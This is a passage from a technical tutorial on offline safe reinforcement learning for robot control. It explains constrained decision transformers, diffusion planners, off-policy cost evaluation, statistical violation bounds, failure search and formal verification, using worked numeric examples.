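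A larger network would not change these figures, because they assume perfect learning from unlimited data. It might imitate the recordings more accurately, but in this example the forgetful clone fails because of what it imitates. Making the network larger also adds no information about whether a passage that nobody recorded is safe.

Requesting zero cost works here because a fifth of the runs have zero cost. Without them, almost no 1,000-step run would start with the label 0, and the network would have to extrapolate its response to that label.

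### How the Constrained Decision Transformer works

Several of DSRL's creators introduced the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) in 2023. It gives every recorded step two labels, the return-to-go and the cost-to-go:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{k\ge t} r_k,\qquad \hat C_t=\sum_{k\ge t} c_k .$$

The network learns to predict the next action from these labels and the states and actions of the last $K$ steps. This is behaviour cloning with extra inputs. CDT can train on dangerous runs because their labels mark them as high-cost.

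At run time the future rewards and costs are unknown, so the engineer chooses the starting values for the requested reward and cost. If the Point robot starts with a requested reward of 20 and a requested cost of 10, and its first step earns a reward of 0.5 and incurs a cost of 1, the next request is a reward of 19.5 and a cost of 9. The engineer can change the requested cost without retraining the network.

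CDT takes the requested cost as an input, but its training objective does not penalise it for exceeding that cost. The network therefore stays within the requested cost only if it has learned how actions differ between low-cost and high-cost runs.

### When few recorded runs match the request

Su and colleagues point out that datasets often contain few runs with a total cost close to the budget. Suppose 2,000 runs have total costs spread evenly between 0 and 200. About 200 stay within a budget of 20, but only about 20 have a total cost between 19 and 21. A request for a total cost of exactly 20 therefore relies mainly on a small part of the safe data. In a simplified driving task with a speed limit of 10, a policy trained only on runs at the limit kept overcorrecting and often exceeded the limit.

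The combination of reward and cost can be rarer still. If no safe run earns more than 15, a request for a reward of 30 and a cost of 20 has no match, and the network may imitate high-reward runs that cost far more. Hu and colleagues describe a remedy based on CDT's own training procedure. It finds the safe run with the highest reward, $\tau^*$, and adds a copy with new labels. For an impossible request of reward $\rho$ and cost $\kappa$, the labels become

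$$\hat R_t+\rho-R(\tau^*),\qquad \hat C_t+\kappa-C(\tau^*).$$

If the best safe run has a reward of 15 and a cost of 12, the procedure copies it and adds 15 to each reward label and 8 to each cost label. The copy starts with a reward label of 30 and a cost label of 20 but keeps the original actions, so the network learns to respond to an impossible request with the best safe behaviour in the data.

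These extra runs reduce the problem but don't solve it. *Certified Safety Curation* trained CDT without them, and its cost rose on all four navigation tasks compared, for example from 65 to 109 on CarGoal2. With the extra runs, CDT's cost was still about 37 or higher on all four tasks, above the budget of 25.

A matching run can also be misleading if its cost was low by luck. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one third of its trips through a narrow passage, and each slip leads to 60 steps in a hazard. The other two thirds of the trips are recorded with zero cost and high reward. A network given a target of high reward and zero cost imitates those trips, but it still slips one third of the time, so its average cost is 20. More recordings of the passage would not correct this, because the lucky trips would still be labeled with zero cost.

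### Asking for a lower cost

An engineer can request less than the real budget to leave a margin for error. The certified-curation study tested this with CDT on fifteen DSRL tasks, using three training runs and 100 test runs for each setting. The table shows the average cost on six of the tasks.

| Task | Budget | Cost with a request of 5 | Cost with a request equal to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
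| Ant | 20 | 5.8 | 13.1 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 6.9 | 21.5 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 10.2 | 32.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 30.3 | 35.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 40.9 | 37.8 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 100.4 | 101.2 |

A request of 5 kept the cost within the budget every time on the speed-limit and Circle tasks, but no request did so on any of the eight Goal and Button tasks.

Where CDT followed the requested cost, it often did better than models trained on selected runs. On DroneRun, with a cost budget of 10, CDT got a reward of 399 and a cost of 0.1 when the requested cost was 2. BC-Safe got a reward of only 160, because its filter discards the fast runs that CDT can still learn from.

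The researchers explain the failures by saying that the datasets don't contain the trade-off CDT tries to learn. But the datasets do contain safe runs. On PointGoal1, a policy trained to imitate those runs had a cost of 12.6 and a reward of 10.4. When asked for a cost of 5, CDT had a reward of 18.5, only slightly less than the 20.0 it had when asked for a cost of 25. The datasets probably lack runs with both a low cost and such a high reward, and CDT seems to have favoured the reward request over the cost request. A test with lower reward requests could check this, but the published sweep varies only the cost request.

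### Retraining the transformer on selected runs

The same researchers also trained CDT on the selections their procedure had certified using a learned safety score and 200 verdicts. They compared CDT with behaviour cloning and contrastive preference learning (CPL), which adjusts a policy directly from comparisons between clips.

With a target of at most 25% unsafe runs, the procedure certified selections on four tasks. The team trained CDT three times on each of three selections per task. All 36 policies stayed within the budget, even though three of the selections were wrongly certified and contained up to 34% unsafe runs. CPL stayed within the budget in 28 of 36 training runs, and all eight failures were on Walker2d.

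Half of CDT's 36 successes are weak evidence that the data selections helped, because CDT was already safe on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when trained on all the data. Its safety improved on the two navigation tasks. Each cell shows the reward, then the cost, which has a budget of 25.

| Task | CDT, all data | CDT, selected data | Clone, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.1, 36.9 | 7.5, 6.8 | 8.5, 8.4 |
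| PointGoal1 | 20.2, 36.8 | 5.2, 5.4 | 7.5, 8.8 |

When trained on selected data, CDT became safe but lost about three quarters of its reward, which left it earning slightly less than the plain clone. The team also left out CDT's extra runs for impossible requests in this training, because those runs need a full range of costs. On the full data, leaving them out made CDT more dangerous, so their absence can't explain the gain in safety.

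With a looser target of 40% unsafe runs, the procedure certified selections on eight tasks, and the three methods had very different results. The table shows the number of selections for which each method's average cost stayed within the budget.

| Tasks | Selections | Clone | CPL | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four speed-limit tasks | 12 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Four navigation tasks | 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
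| Total | 24 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

CDT exceeded the budget on at least one selection for every navigation task. The clone exceeded it only on Swimmer, where it did worse than CDT on one selection, with an average cost of 96 compared with 18 for CDT.

The exact counts for CDT are uncertain because two tables in the preprint list different costs for it on CarGoal2. One lists 20.6, which is within the budget, while the other lists 35.5 to 49.6 across the three selections. Both tables show CDT exceeding the budget on PointGoal1.

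### Does the transformer seek out unsafe runs?

The researchers suggest that a clone averages over its training runs and so mostly behaves like the safe majority, whereas a policy conditioned on high reward imitates the unsafe minority. Suppose the selected training data contains 70 careful runs with a reward of 10 and 30 reckless runs with a reward of 20. A clone mostly imitates the careful runs, but a policy conditioned on a reward of 20 imitates the reckless ones because only they earned that reward.

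Some of the results fit this account well. Across the three looser selections for CarGoal1, the share of unsafe runs rose from 29% to 32% and then 36%. CDT's reward rose from 14.6 to 15.5 and then 23.2, and its cost rose from 17.5 to 18.9 and then 36.2. The clone's reward stayed between 9.4 and 10.5 and its cost below 10.

But the account doesn't explain why CDT was safe on every stricter selection. Those selections still contained unsafe runs, and in the example above, a request for a reward of 20 would match only reckless runs even if there were 5 of them instead of 30. On PointGoal1, CDT had a reward of 2.6 and a cost of 6.8 when 24% of the selected runs were unsafe, but a reward of 19.3 and a cost of 28.7 when 28% were. An increase of four percentage points seems too small to cause such a jump. The selections also differ in size and in which runs they contain, and a few fast runs near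 the cutoff may have made the difference.

The speed-limit tasks are another difficulty because high-reward runs tend to have high costs there too. In the full datasets, the rank correlation between reward and cost is 0.50 on Ant and 0.31 to 0.42 on the four navigation tasks. Yet CDT's cost on Ant was at most 7 even when 40% of the selected runs were unsafe. On most of the speed-limit tasks, CDT also followed its cost request on the full data. Unsafe runs therefore seem to do most harm when the network also fails to follow the cost request.

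Training clones to favor higher rewards was not enough to make them unsafe either. The team trained clones on selections in which runs with higher rewards appeared more often. At a medium setting, these runs appeared up to about 55 times as often as runs with low rewards. Across several settings, the clones stayed within the budget in 39 of 40 tests on selections that met the 25% target. However, the team didn't test them on the looser navigation selections where CDT failed.

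On CarRun, only 5% of the 98 selected runs were unsafe, and a plain behavior-cloned policy had an average cost of 0.65 against a budget of 10. Yet one of three CDT policies exceeded the budget, with a cost of 11.1. The researchers attribute this to CDT's attempt to reach higher rewards than those in the data. This is more plausible than the explanation based on averaging, because there were so few unsafe runs to imitate, but it rests on a single policy.

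### Giving every safe run the same starting cost

B2R, the method by Su and colleagues, changes CDT's labels so that all safe runs match the request. It deletes every run over the budget $\kappa$ and then shifts the cost labels of each remaining run:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\kappa-C(\tau)=\kappa-\sum_{k<t}c_k .$$

The right-hand side shows that the new label is the budget left after the costs so far, whereas CDT's original label is the cost still to come. For a run with a total cost of 5 and a budget of 20, the original label falls from 5 to 0, and the new one falls from 20 to 15.

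In the example with 2,000 runs, about 200 safe runs now start from a cost label of 20, instead of only the 20 or so runs whose actual cost was about 20. The network no longer has to learn from sparse data how behaviour changes with the requested cost. It still receives a requested reward, and the filter still keeps runs that were safe only by luck.

B2R stayed within the cost limit on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, BC-Safe did so on 31 without using memory or requests, so deleting the unsafe runs may account for much of B2R's safety. B2R also changes how the transformer represents the order of steps, so comparing it with CDT can't show how much the new labels contribute.

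### Adding value estimates to the transformer

Deleting unsafe runs also removes their useful parts. Suppose one run reaches the middle of the floor safely and then crosses a hazard, while another crosses a hazard first and then drives safely from the middle to the goal. A good policy could join the two safe halves, but the cost labels don't directly show that these halves are safe, because both runs have high total costs.

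The Q-learning penalised transformer (QPT), by Hu and colleagues, keeps all the runs and adds reward and cost value functions to the training objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}-\alpha_1\,\mathbb E[Q_r(s,\hat a)]+\alpha_2\,\mathbb E[Q_c(s,\hat a)] .$$

Here $\hat a$ is the transformer's action, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weight of each estimate. At run time, QPT uses the same estimates to discard actions that appear to exceed the cost limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. The engineer no longer has to find a suitable reward request by trial and error.

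This makes the policy depend again on cost estimates, which can be too low where data are sparse. The imitation term limits the damage by keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour. But as published, the training targets for both the reward and cost value functions use the lower of two networks' estimates, which is cautious for reward but leads to underestimates of cost. If both cost estimates are right on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower one is about 0.56 too low on average.

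Hu and colleagues report that QPT outperformed the methods they compared it with across the 38 DSRL tasks and adapted to new cost limits without retraining. Their theoretical analysis covers only systems with almost no randomness, which leaves out cases like the slipping wheels.

### Separating the cost limit from the reward in a diffusion planner

A sequence model chooses one action at a time, and small errors can build up over a run. To reduce this, *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that generates whole stretches of a trajectory at once. The planner carries out the first few steps of each plan, then makes a new one. In a diagnostic test, it accumulated less error than step-by-step prediction.

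Many earlier diffusion planners use a separate network to predict the cost of a plan while it still contains noise, and adjust the plan to lower that prediction. Chen and colleagues found that such predictions had a low and unstable correlation with the true cost on several DSRL tasks. Their method, SDGD, instead aims for the distribution

$$p^*(\tau\mid \kappa)\ \propto\ p_D(\tau)\;\mathbf 1\{C(\tau)\le\kappa\}\;e^{\lambda R(\tau)},$$

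where $p_D$ is the distribution of recorded trajectories. The cost limit determines which trajectories are allowed, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the planner prefers high reward among them.

For example, suppose 60% of the recorded plans are careful, with a reward of 10 and no cost. Another 10% are faster but still safe, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 15, and the other 30% are shortcuts with a reward of 30 and a cost of 60. A cost limit of 20 excludes the shortcuts regardless of their reward. The faster safe plans then make up 14% of the distribution at $\lambda=0$, 31% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 77% at $\lambda=0.3$. If the data contained no faster safe plans, their share would be zero at any $\lambda$.

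The real planner only approximates this distribution. It favours plans within the cost limit by using classifier-free guidance, which OASIS also uses to generate safe data. It then adjusts each plan towards a higher predicted reward, which can raise the cost because features that predict high reward often predict high cost.

Chen and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every training trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, the part a planner would carry out before replanning. A shortcut with a reward of 30 and a penalty of 25 then counts as 5. They don't penalize later costs because a new plan may still avoid them. But replanning won't help if the robot is already too close to a wall to stop, and the penalty doesn't apply until the collision falls within the first few steps.

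SDGD met the cost limit on 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks and had the highest reward of the safe methods on 21. The limit can also change during a run without retraining the model.

### Adapting to an unfamiliar task at run time

In-context policies learn from histories of several attempts at the same task. One such policy, a transformer called Safe AD, was originally trained on the histories of a safe online learner. With this data, it rarely reached the goal in a car task and had a negative reward in two running tasks. Kwon and colleagues suspected that the data was the cause, because the histories show a learner improving under one fixed cost budget but don't show how to search for a hidden goal at low cost or how to behave with a smaller budget.

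They therefore recorded a purpose-built teacher, which receives no more information than the transformer. In the navigation tasks, the teacher explores until it earns its first reward, exploring more when more of the budget remains. It then uses what it has found while staying within the remaining budget. In a grid world, for example, it repeats the shortest known path that has never incurred a cost.

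Their method A-Lag also adds an adjustable penalty at run time. A small extra network $\hat c$ predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the policy becomes

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(x,a)},$$

where $x$ contains the current state and the history. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at 0, rises after an attempt that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. Suppose the transformer drives on with a probability of 80% and turns with 20%, and the predicted costs are 1 and 0. With $\lambda=2$, the probability of driving on falls to 35%.

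A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments but earned less reward in four. Its penalty takes effect only after it has exceeded the budget at least once, so it suits tasks where an early violation is tolerable. It also predicts only the cost of the next step, which for a robot approaching a wall is zero until just before the crash. Kwon and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that A-Lag meets the budget.

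### Separating the network from the rest of the method

The DSRL results for B2R, QPT and SDGD compare whole methods, so they can't show whether a transformer or a diffusion model makes better use of the same data. SDGD differs from CDT in its network, its cost condition and its treatment of reward. B2R and SDGD both replace CDT's target of a particular cost with an upper limit, which any run with a lower cost also satisfies. Part of their advantage could come from this change in the labels, which is unrelated to the type of network.

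The retraining experiment provides better evidence because it varied both the data and the learner. On the navigation tasks, looser selections often made CDT unsafe but never made the clone unsafe, so the effect of the data depended on the learner. However, CDT differs from the clone in both memory and requests, and the team trained neither a transformer without requests nor a feed-forward network with them. Training all four combinations on the strict and loose selections would separate the effects of the two features. If a feed-forward network with requests failed on the same selections as CDT, the requests would be the more likely cause.

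Kwon and colleagues kept the transformer architecture the same and varied the budgets in its training histories. Varied budgets raised reward and lowered cost in the grid world and in one of the two running tasks. This is an effect of the training data, but the test can't show whether another architecture would respond differently.

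## Testing a learned policy for safety

Researchers compared the architectures above by running the finished policies in a simulator. Running a policy shows what it does, including any accidents it causes. Engineers can also use **off-policy evaluation**, which estimates a policy's cost from old recordings without running it. This causes no accidents, but gaps in the recordings affect the estimate.

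Steier describes off-policy evaluation as a natural check before deployment. He notes that evaluating a policy is easier than finding a good one, because the data only have to cover what that one policy does.

### Reweighting old runs

**Importance sampling** averages the recorded costs but gives more weight to runs that the new policy would be more likely to produce. With $n$ recorded runs from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$, the weight of run $i$ and the estimated cost are

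$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J_c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,C(\tau_i).$$

The estimate is right on average if the engineer knows $\pi_b$ and if $\pi_b$ has some chance of taking each action the new policy might take. However, a single estimate can be far off.

Suppose the Point robot decides once per run whether to drive through a narrow passage or go around it. The recorded drivers chose the passage 2% of the time, and the new policy chooses it 80% of the time. A recorded run through the passage therefore has a weight of 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, while a detour has a weight of about 0.2. As in the earlier example, the wheels slip on one in three trips through the passage. A run with a slip has a cost of 60, and all other runs have a cost of zero. The average cost of a trip through the passage is therefore 20, and the new policy's true cost is 0.8 × 20 = 16.

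On average, 2 of 100 recorded runs go through the passage. The table shows what the engineer would estimate from a dataset with exactly two such runs.

| Slips in the two runs | Probability | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0 |
| 1 | 44% | 24 |
| 2 | 11% | 48 |

These estimates average 16, but even the closest is off by 8. If the budget is 20, more than half of these datasets would make a safe policy look unsafe. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is about 3, so the 100 runs give about as much information as 3 runs of the new policy.

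There is also a 13% chance that none of the 100 runs goes through the passage, which would make the estimated cost 0. The average weight would then be only 0.2 when it should be close to 1, so the engineer could tell that something is missing.

Longer runs make the problem worse because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the drivers to take each action in a recorded run, that run's weight after 100 steps is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

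### Fitted cost evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed a method without such weights, called fitted Q evaluation (FQE). To estimate cost, it repeatedly trains a cost value function to match

$$y=c+\gamma\,Q_c\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

on the recorded steps. It then averages $Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the starting states. The policy stays fixed throughout, so FQE doesn't search for actions with low estimates, which was a major source of error during training. It also doesn't need to know how likely the recorded drivers were to take each action.

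FQE can still make extrapolation errors, such as estimating a cost of zero for a passage that no recorded run enters. Measuring the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data may not reveal such an error. All the resamples lack the same runs, so the estimates may agree closely and all be wrong. Poor coverage tends to make importance sampling visibly unstable, whereas an FQE estimate can be stable and still biased.

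FQE also estimates only the expected cost. Importance sampling can also estimate the share of runs that exceed the budget, if the engineer replaces each run's cost with 1 when it is over budget and 0 when it isn't. Some methods start from a value estimate and correct it with importance weights, which reduces the variance but doesn't supply missing data.

### How much coverage matters in practice

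*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows both problems in an experiment with discount policies. One log came from a single policy that sometimes chose actions at random, so the log included every action. Importance sampling on its 500 trajectories had an effective sample size of about 1.5. The FQE estimates had a −0.04 correlation with the true values, so they were useless for ranking the policies.

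The log contained all the actions but few of the states that the best policy visited most, because that policy spent 75% of its time at reference discounts lower than 99% of those in the log. FQE's estimate of this policy's value was off by 0.23, a large error given that the true values of all the policies differed by at most 0.34. With a log from a mixture of older policies, the error fell to 0.03. The experiment measured reward, but the estimation problem is the same for cost.

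*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) varied coverage by mixing data from the policy under evaluation with data from a very different one. Most of the methods it tested for choosing between estimators became less accurate as the share of data from the policy under evaluation fell. There is also no settled way to measure coverage. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a new measure for value functions that are linear in known features, because earlier definitions conflicted.

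One safeguard is to reject policies that the data barely cover before comparing the estimated values of the rest. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) does this for ventilator control by training a neural network to score how typical a policy's actions are of the recorded treatment. From the saved versions of each policy, it keeps the most typical 10% and picks the one with the highest FQE value. Because the network scores actions only in recorded patient states, this check can miss a policy that leads patients into states unlike those in the data.

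### What a test without violations shows

Once engineers can run the policy, they can count how many runs exceed the budget. If $k$ of $n$ independent runs do so, the **Clopper-Pearson** upper bound on the true violation rate is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta .$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer violations if the true rate is $p$. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. The bound is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it.

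With no violations, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n=\delta$, so $p=1-\delta^{1/n}$. For 300 runs and $\delta=0.05$, $p=1-0.05^{1/300}$, or about 1%. A policy that violates the limit in one run out of a hundred would still complete all 300 runs without a violation about 5% of the time.

| Runs, all without a violation | Highest violation rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
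| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One violation in 300 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs use only 10 arrangements of the hazards, with 30 runs each, and the arrangement determines whether the robot violates the limit. The test then contains only 10 independent results, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

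Choosing a policy by its test results also invalidates the bound. If an engineer tests 20 policies that each have a true violation rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a violation. The engineer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new runs.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose the policy never violates the limit on a dry floor but does so in 20% of runs on a wet one. If the floor is wet one day in ten, the overall violation rate is 2%, but tests on a dry floor would find no violations, however many were run.

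### Violation bounds for the certified-curation policies

*Certified Safety Curation* certifies a limit on the share of unsafe runs in the training data, and it also tests the resulting policies. Each policy was run 100 times on its task, and Clopper-Pearson bounds were calculated at 90% confidence. The table shows the bounds pooled over all fifteen tasks, with five of the tasks shown separately for comparison. The calibrated selection is the one the procedure returned, whether or not it was certified.

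| Task | All data | Truly safe runs | Calibrated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 tasks pooled | 0.627 | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| Ant | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.637 | 0.221 | 0.175 |
| Swimmer | 0.815 | 0.486 | 0.427 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 0.289 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.912 | 0.648 | 0.867 |

Selecting data cut the pooled bound by almost two thirds. But even for policies cloned from truly safe runs, up to about a quarter of runs could still exceed the budget, because most of these policies keep only their average cost within it.

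The pooled figures describe a run on a task chosen at random from the fifteen, but anyone using these policies would have a particular task in mind. The policies for Ant are much safer than the pooled figure of 0.224 suggests, and those for PointCircle2 are far more dangerous. Pooling also hides differences between methods. The bound for the calibrated selection was lower than the bound for the truly safe runs on 12 tasks, but it was more than three times as high on PointCircle1.

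Even the figures for single tasks combine five training runs of each selective method. On PointCircle1, two of the five policies from the calibrated selection had average costs of 59.1 and 27.6, over the budget of 25, while the other three averaged between 4.7 and 7.3. The researchers couldn't reliably identify the policies that exceeded the budget from the training data. The size of the selection and its share of unsafe runs each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost, so an engineer has to test the policy that will control the machine.

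### Bounding the average cost

A limit on average cost calls for a different bound, because a count of violations doesn't show how large they were. The researchers used an empirical Bernstein bound. For $n$ runs with average cost $\bar C$, sample variance $V$ and a highest possible cost of 1,000, it is

$$\bar C+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\times 1{,}000\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

The last term allows for rare, very high-cost runs that the test may have missed. At 90% confidence and 100 runs, this term alone is about 71, so the test couldn't confirm that the policy meets a cost budget of 25 even if every run had zero cost. With 2,000 runs, the term falls to 3.5.

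The researchers therefore ran each policy another 2,000 times. The calibrated selection's average cost was within the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, as it had been with 100 runs. On 10 of these, the bound was also within the budget for all five policies. On CarButton2, the average cost was 18.4, but the highest bound was 26.1, over the budget of 25.

### Testing several budgets

Many earlier studies tested policies at a single cost budget. Liu and colleagues use three budgets per task in DSRL to test whether a method can adapt to stricter and looser limits. For example, a policy with a constant cost of 15 meets budgets of 20, 40 and 80, but it doesn't use the larger budgets to earn more reward.

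DSRL's published scores average the results at three budgets, so they can hide a failure at the strictest one. Chemingui and colleagues avoid this by listing O3SRL's results for each budget separately.

Even when the budget is fixed, the ranking of policies depends on what the test measures. Suppose an engineer runs each of three policies 100 times with a budget of 20.

| Policy | Costs in 100 runs | Average cost | Runs over budget | Worst run |
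|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 runs at 0, 10 at 150 | 15 | 10% | 150 |
| B | 60 runs at 0, 40 at 30 | 12 | 40% | 30 |
| C | All at 22 | 22 | 100% | 22 |

B has the lowest average cost, A has the fewest violations, and C has the lowest cost in its worst run. If cost measures wear on a gearbox, the average may matter most. If any run over budget damages the machine, A is the best choice. C is preferable if the machine can tolerate a cost of 25 but not 30.

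This also happens with real test results. On Swimmer, the clones from the calibrated selection exceeded the budget in fewer runs than the clones of truly safe runs, but their average cost was higher (59 compared with 37), so their violations must have been larger.

The worst run is the least stable of the three measures because it tends to get worse as testing continues. An accident with a 1% probability per run has an 18% chance of happening at least once in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 300. Comparing the worst runs of two policies is therefore fair only if both policies were tested for the same number of runs.

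### Searching for rare failures

Random tests usually miss rare failures, so engineers also search for conditions that make a policy fail. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two search methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the researchers add errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

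Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to choose the sensor errors. Its reward is higher for collisions and for errors that are likely under an assumed model of the sensor. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) trains a diffusion model to generate sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on them.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision |
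|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% |

Both searches also used 1,000 training runs, so the comparison is closer to 1,300 runs against 2,000. The searches still found collisions that random testing missed.

AST deliberately chose harmful errors, so the 94.6% is not the truck's collision rate. Under the assumed error model, the 2,000 random runs imply a collision rate below about 0.15% at 95% confidence. AST tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, using much less likely errors than DiFS. DiFS found more varied collisions, but only nine. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

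The planner combines rules with optimisation and is not a learned policy, but both methods need only its inputs and outputs, so they could test a learned policy in the same way. This search varied only the position errors for one nearby vehicle, so it could not find, for example, a failure caused by a vehicle that the sensors missed completely.

Failures found in simulation may also not occur on the real machine. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines many easy-to-run tests, such as simulator runs, with a few tests of the target system.

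1. **Look for new situations.** The method groups the scenarios already tested on the target and favours candidates outside or between these groups.
2. **Predict the danger.** A model trained on the target tests predicts how dangerous each candidate is. Cheap tests of similar scenarios then correct the prediction.
3. **Test and update.** The target system runs a varied batch of the scenarios with high predicted danger, and the model learns from the results.

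The correction in step 2 uses the difference between two simulator averages. Suppose the model predicts an average danger of 0.5 for a few scenarios near the candidate, and the same scenarios average 0.4 in the simulator. A larger simulated sample from the same neighbourhood averages 0.6. If the correction factor is 0.8, the corrected prediction is 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.66. The method estimates this factor from how closely the two systems' results vary together.

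Parashar and colleagues tested the method on driving, robot manipulation, a walking robot and vehicle detection in images. With the same number of target tests, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. But in the driving-planner and manipulation tasks, the "target" was itself a simulation. The method also chose from a fixed collection of scenarios, so it couldn't find failures in situations outside it.

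*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) searches for failures by testing the scenarios expected to be hardest first, while spreading its tests across the possible inputs. The method assumes that failures cluster together, so it may miss isolated ones.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) notes that searching for counterexamples is an effective way to find bugs, but failing to find any does not guarantee that none exist. Ruling out violations for all states in a region requires formal verification.

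### Conformal bounds

**Conformal prediction** uses test results to set an upper limit on the cost of the next run, without assuming a particular distribution of costs. Suppose an engineer runs a policy 99 times and sorts the total costs. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its cost is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th lowest recorded cost. If that recorded cost is 18, the engineer can predict with 95% confidence that the next run's total cost will be at most 18.

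Up to one run in twenty is allowed to exceed this limit, by any amount. The 5% is an average over situations, so a policy might stay below the limit on every open floor but exceed it in most of the narrow passages.

If the calibration runs come from an older policy, the method has to reweight them, and poor coverage becomes a problem again. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses weights that give calibration case $i$ a share of

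$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j+w_{\text{new}}},$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new case. In the passage example, the 100 recorded runs had a total weight of about 100, and a new run through the passage has a weight of 40. The new run's own share is then 40/140, or 29%. This is more than the 5% that a 95% limit may leave uncovered, so the method can't give a finite cost limit for such a run. That is at least an honest answer, provided the weights are correct. The study's proof also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution.

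Conditions often change while a robot is running, so some methods keep adjusting their safety margin. For example, a method might widen its margin by 0.09 each time a prediction fails and narrow it by 0.01 each time one holds. The margin stays steady in the long run only if about one prediction in ten fails.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies this idea to a safety filter. Its method, ACoFi, predicts a bound on the learned safety value of the next state and adjusts the threshold at which a backup policy takes over. It becomes more cautious after wrong predictions. The paper proves that if a designer chooses an error rate of 10%, the bound will hold for about 90% of steps in the long run.

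The theorem doesn't restrict when the errors occur. In a 1,000-step run, 100 wrong predictions could all fall in the few moments when the robot is close to a hazard. The bound also applies to the learned safety value, which only approximates the robot's true safety. If the network wrongly rates the inside of an unrecorded passage as safe, ACoFi can predict that rating correctly at every step while the robot drives into a hazard.

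## Formal verification of learned policies

Test runs can show that a policy rarely causes violations, but not that it never does. The goal of formal verification is to prove that a policy avoids violations from every starting state in a given set. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, so it may not hold for the machine itself if the model is inaccurate.

### What a proof covers

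Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, list what engineers must specify before they can prove anything:

- the set $I$ of starting states
- a model $f$ of how the system moves
- the range $E$ of possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind
- the set $A$ of unsafe states
- the number of time steps $T$
- the operating domain $D$, the region over which they want to certify the system

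With time steps of length $\delta$, a state $x$ can lead to any state of the form

$$x'=x+\delta\,\big(f(x)+\pi(x)+e\big),\qquad e\in E.$$

Let $R_t$ be the set of all states that the system could be in after $t$ steps. The policy is safe if

$$R_t\cap A=\varnothing\quad\text{for every } t=0,1,\dots,T.$$

This condition covers every sequence of disturbances within the range, however unlikely. But the proof doesn't cover a danger that the engineers leave out of $A$, just as a policy can't learn to avoid a danger that nobody labelled.

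Many tools do a simpler check that covers one decision at a time, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call step-wise verification in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. For example, a tool might prove that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses to drive forward, for any sensor noise within a given range. Such tools are the most mature, but they don't check what happens after the decision. A robot that brakes in front of a wall passes even if it is already moving too fast to stop.

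### One control step by hand

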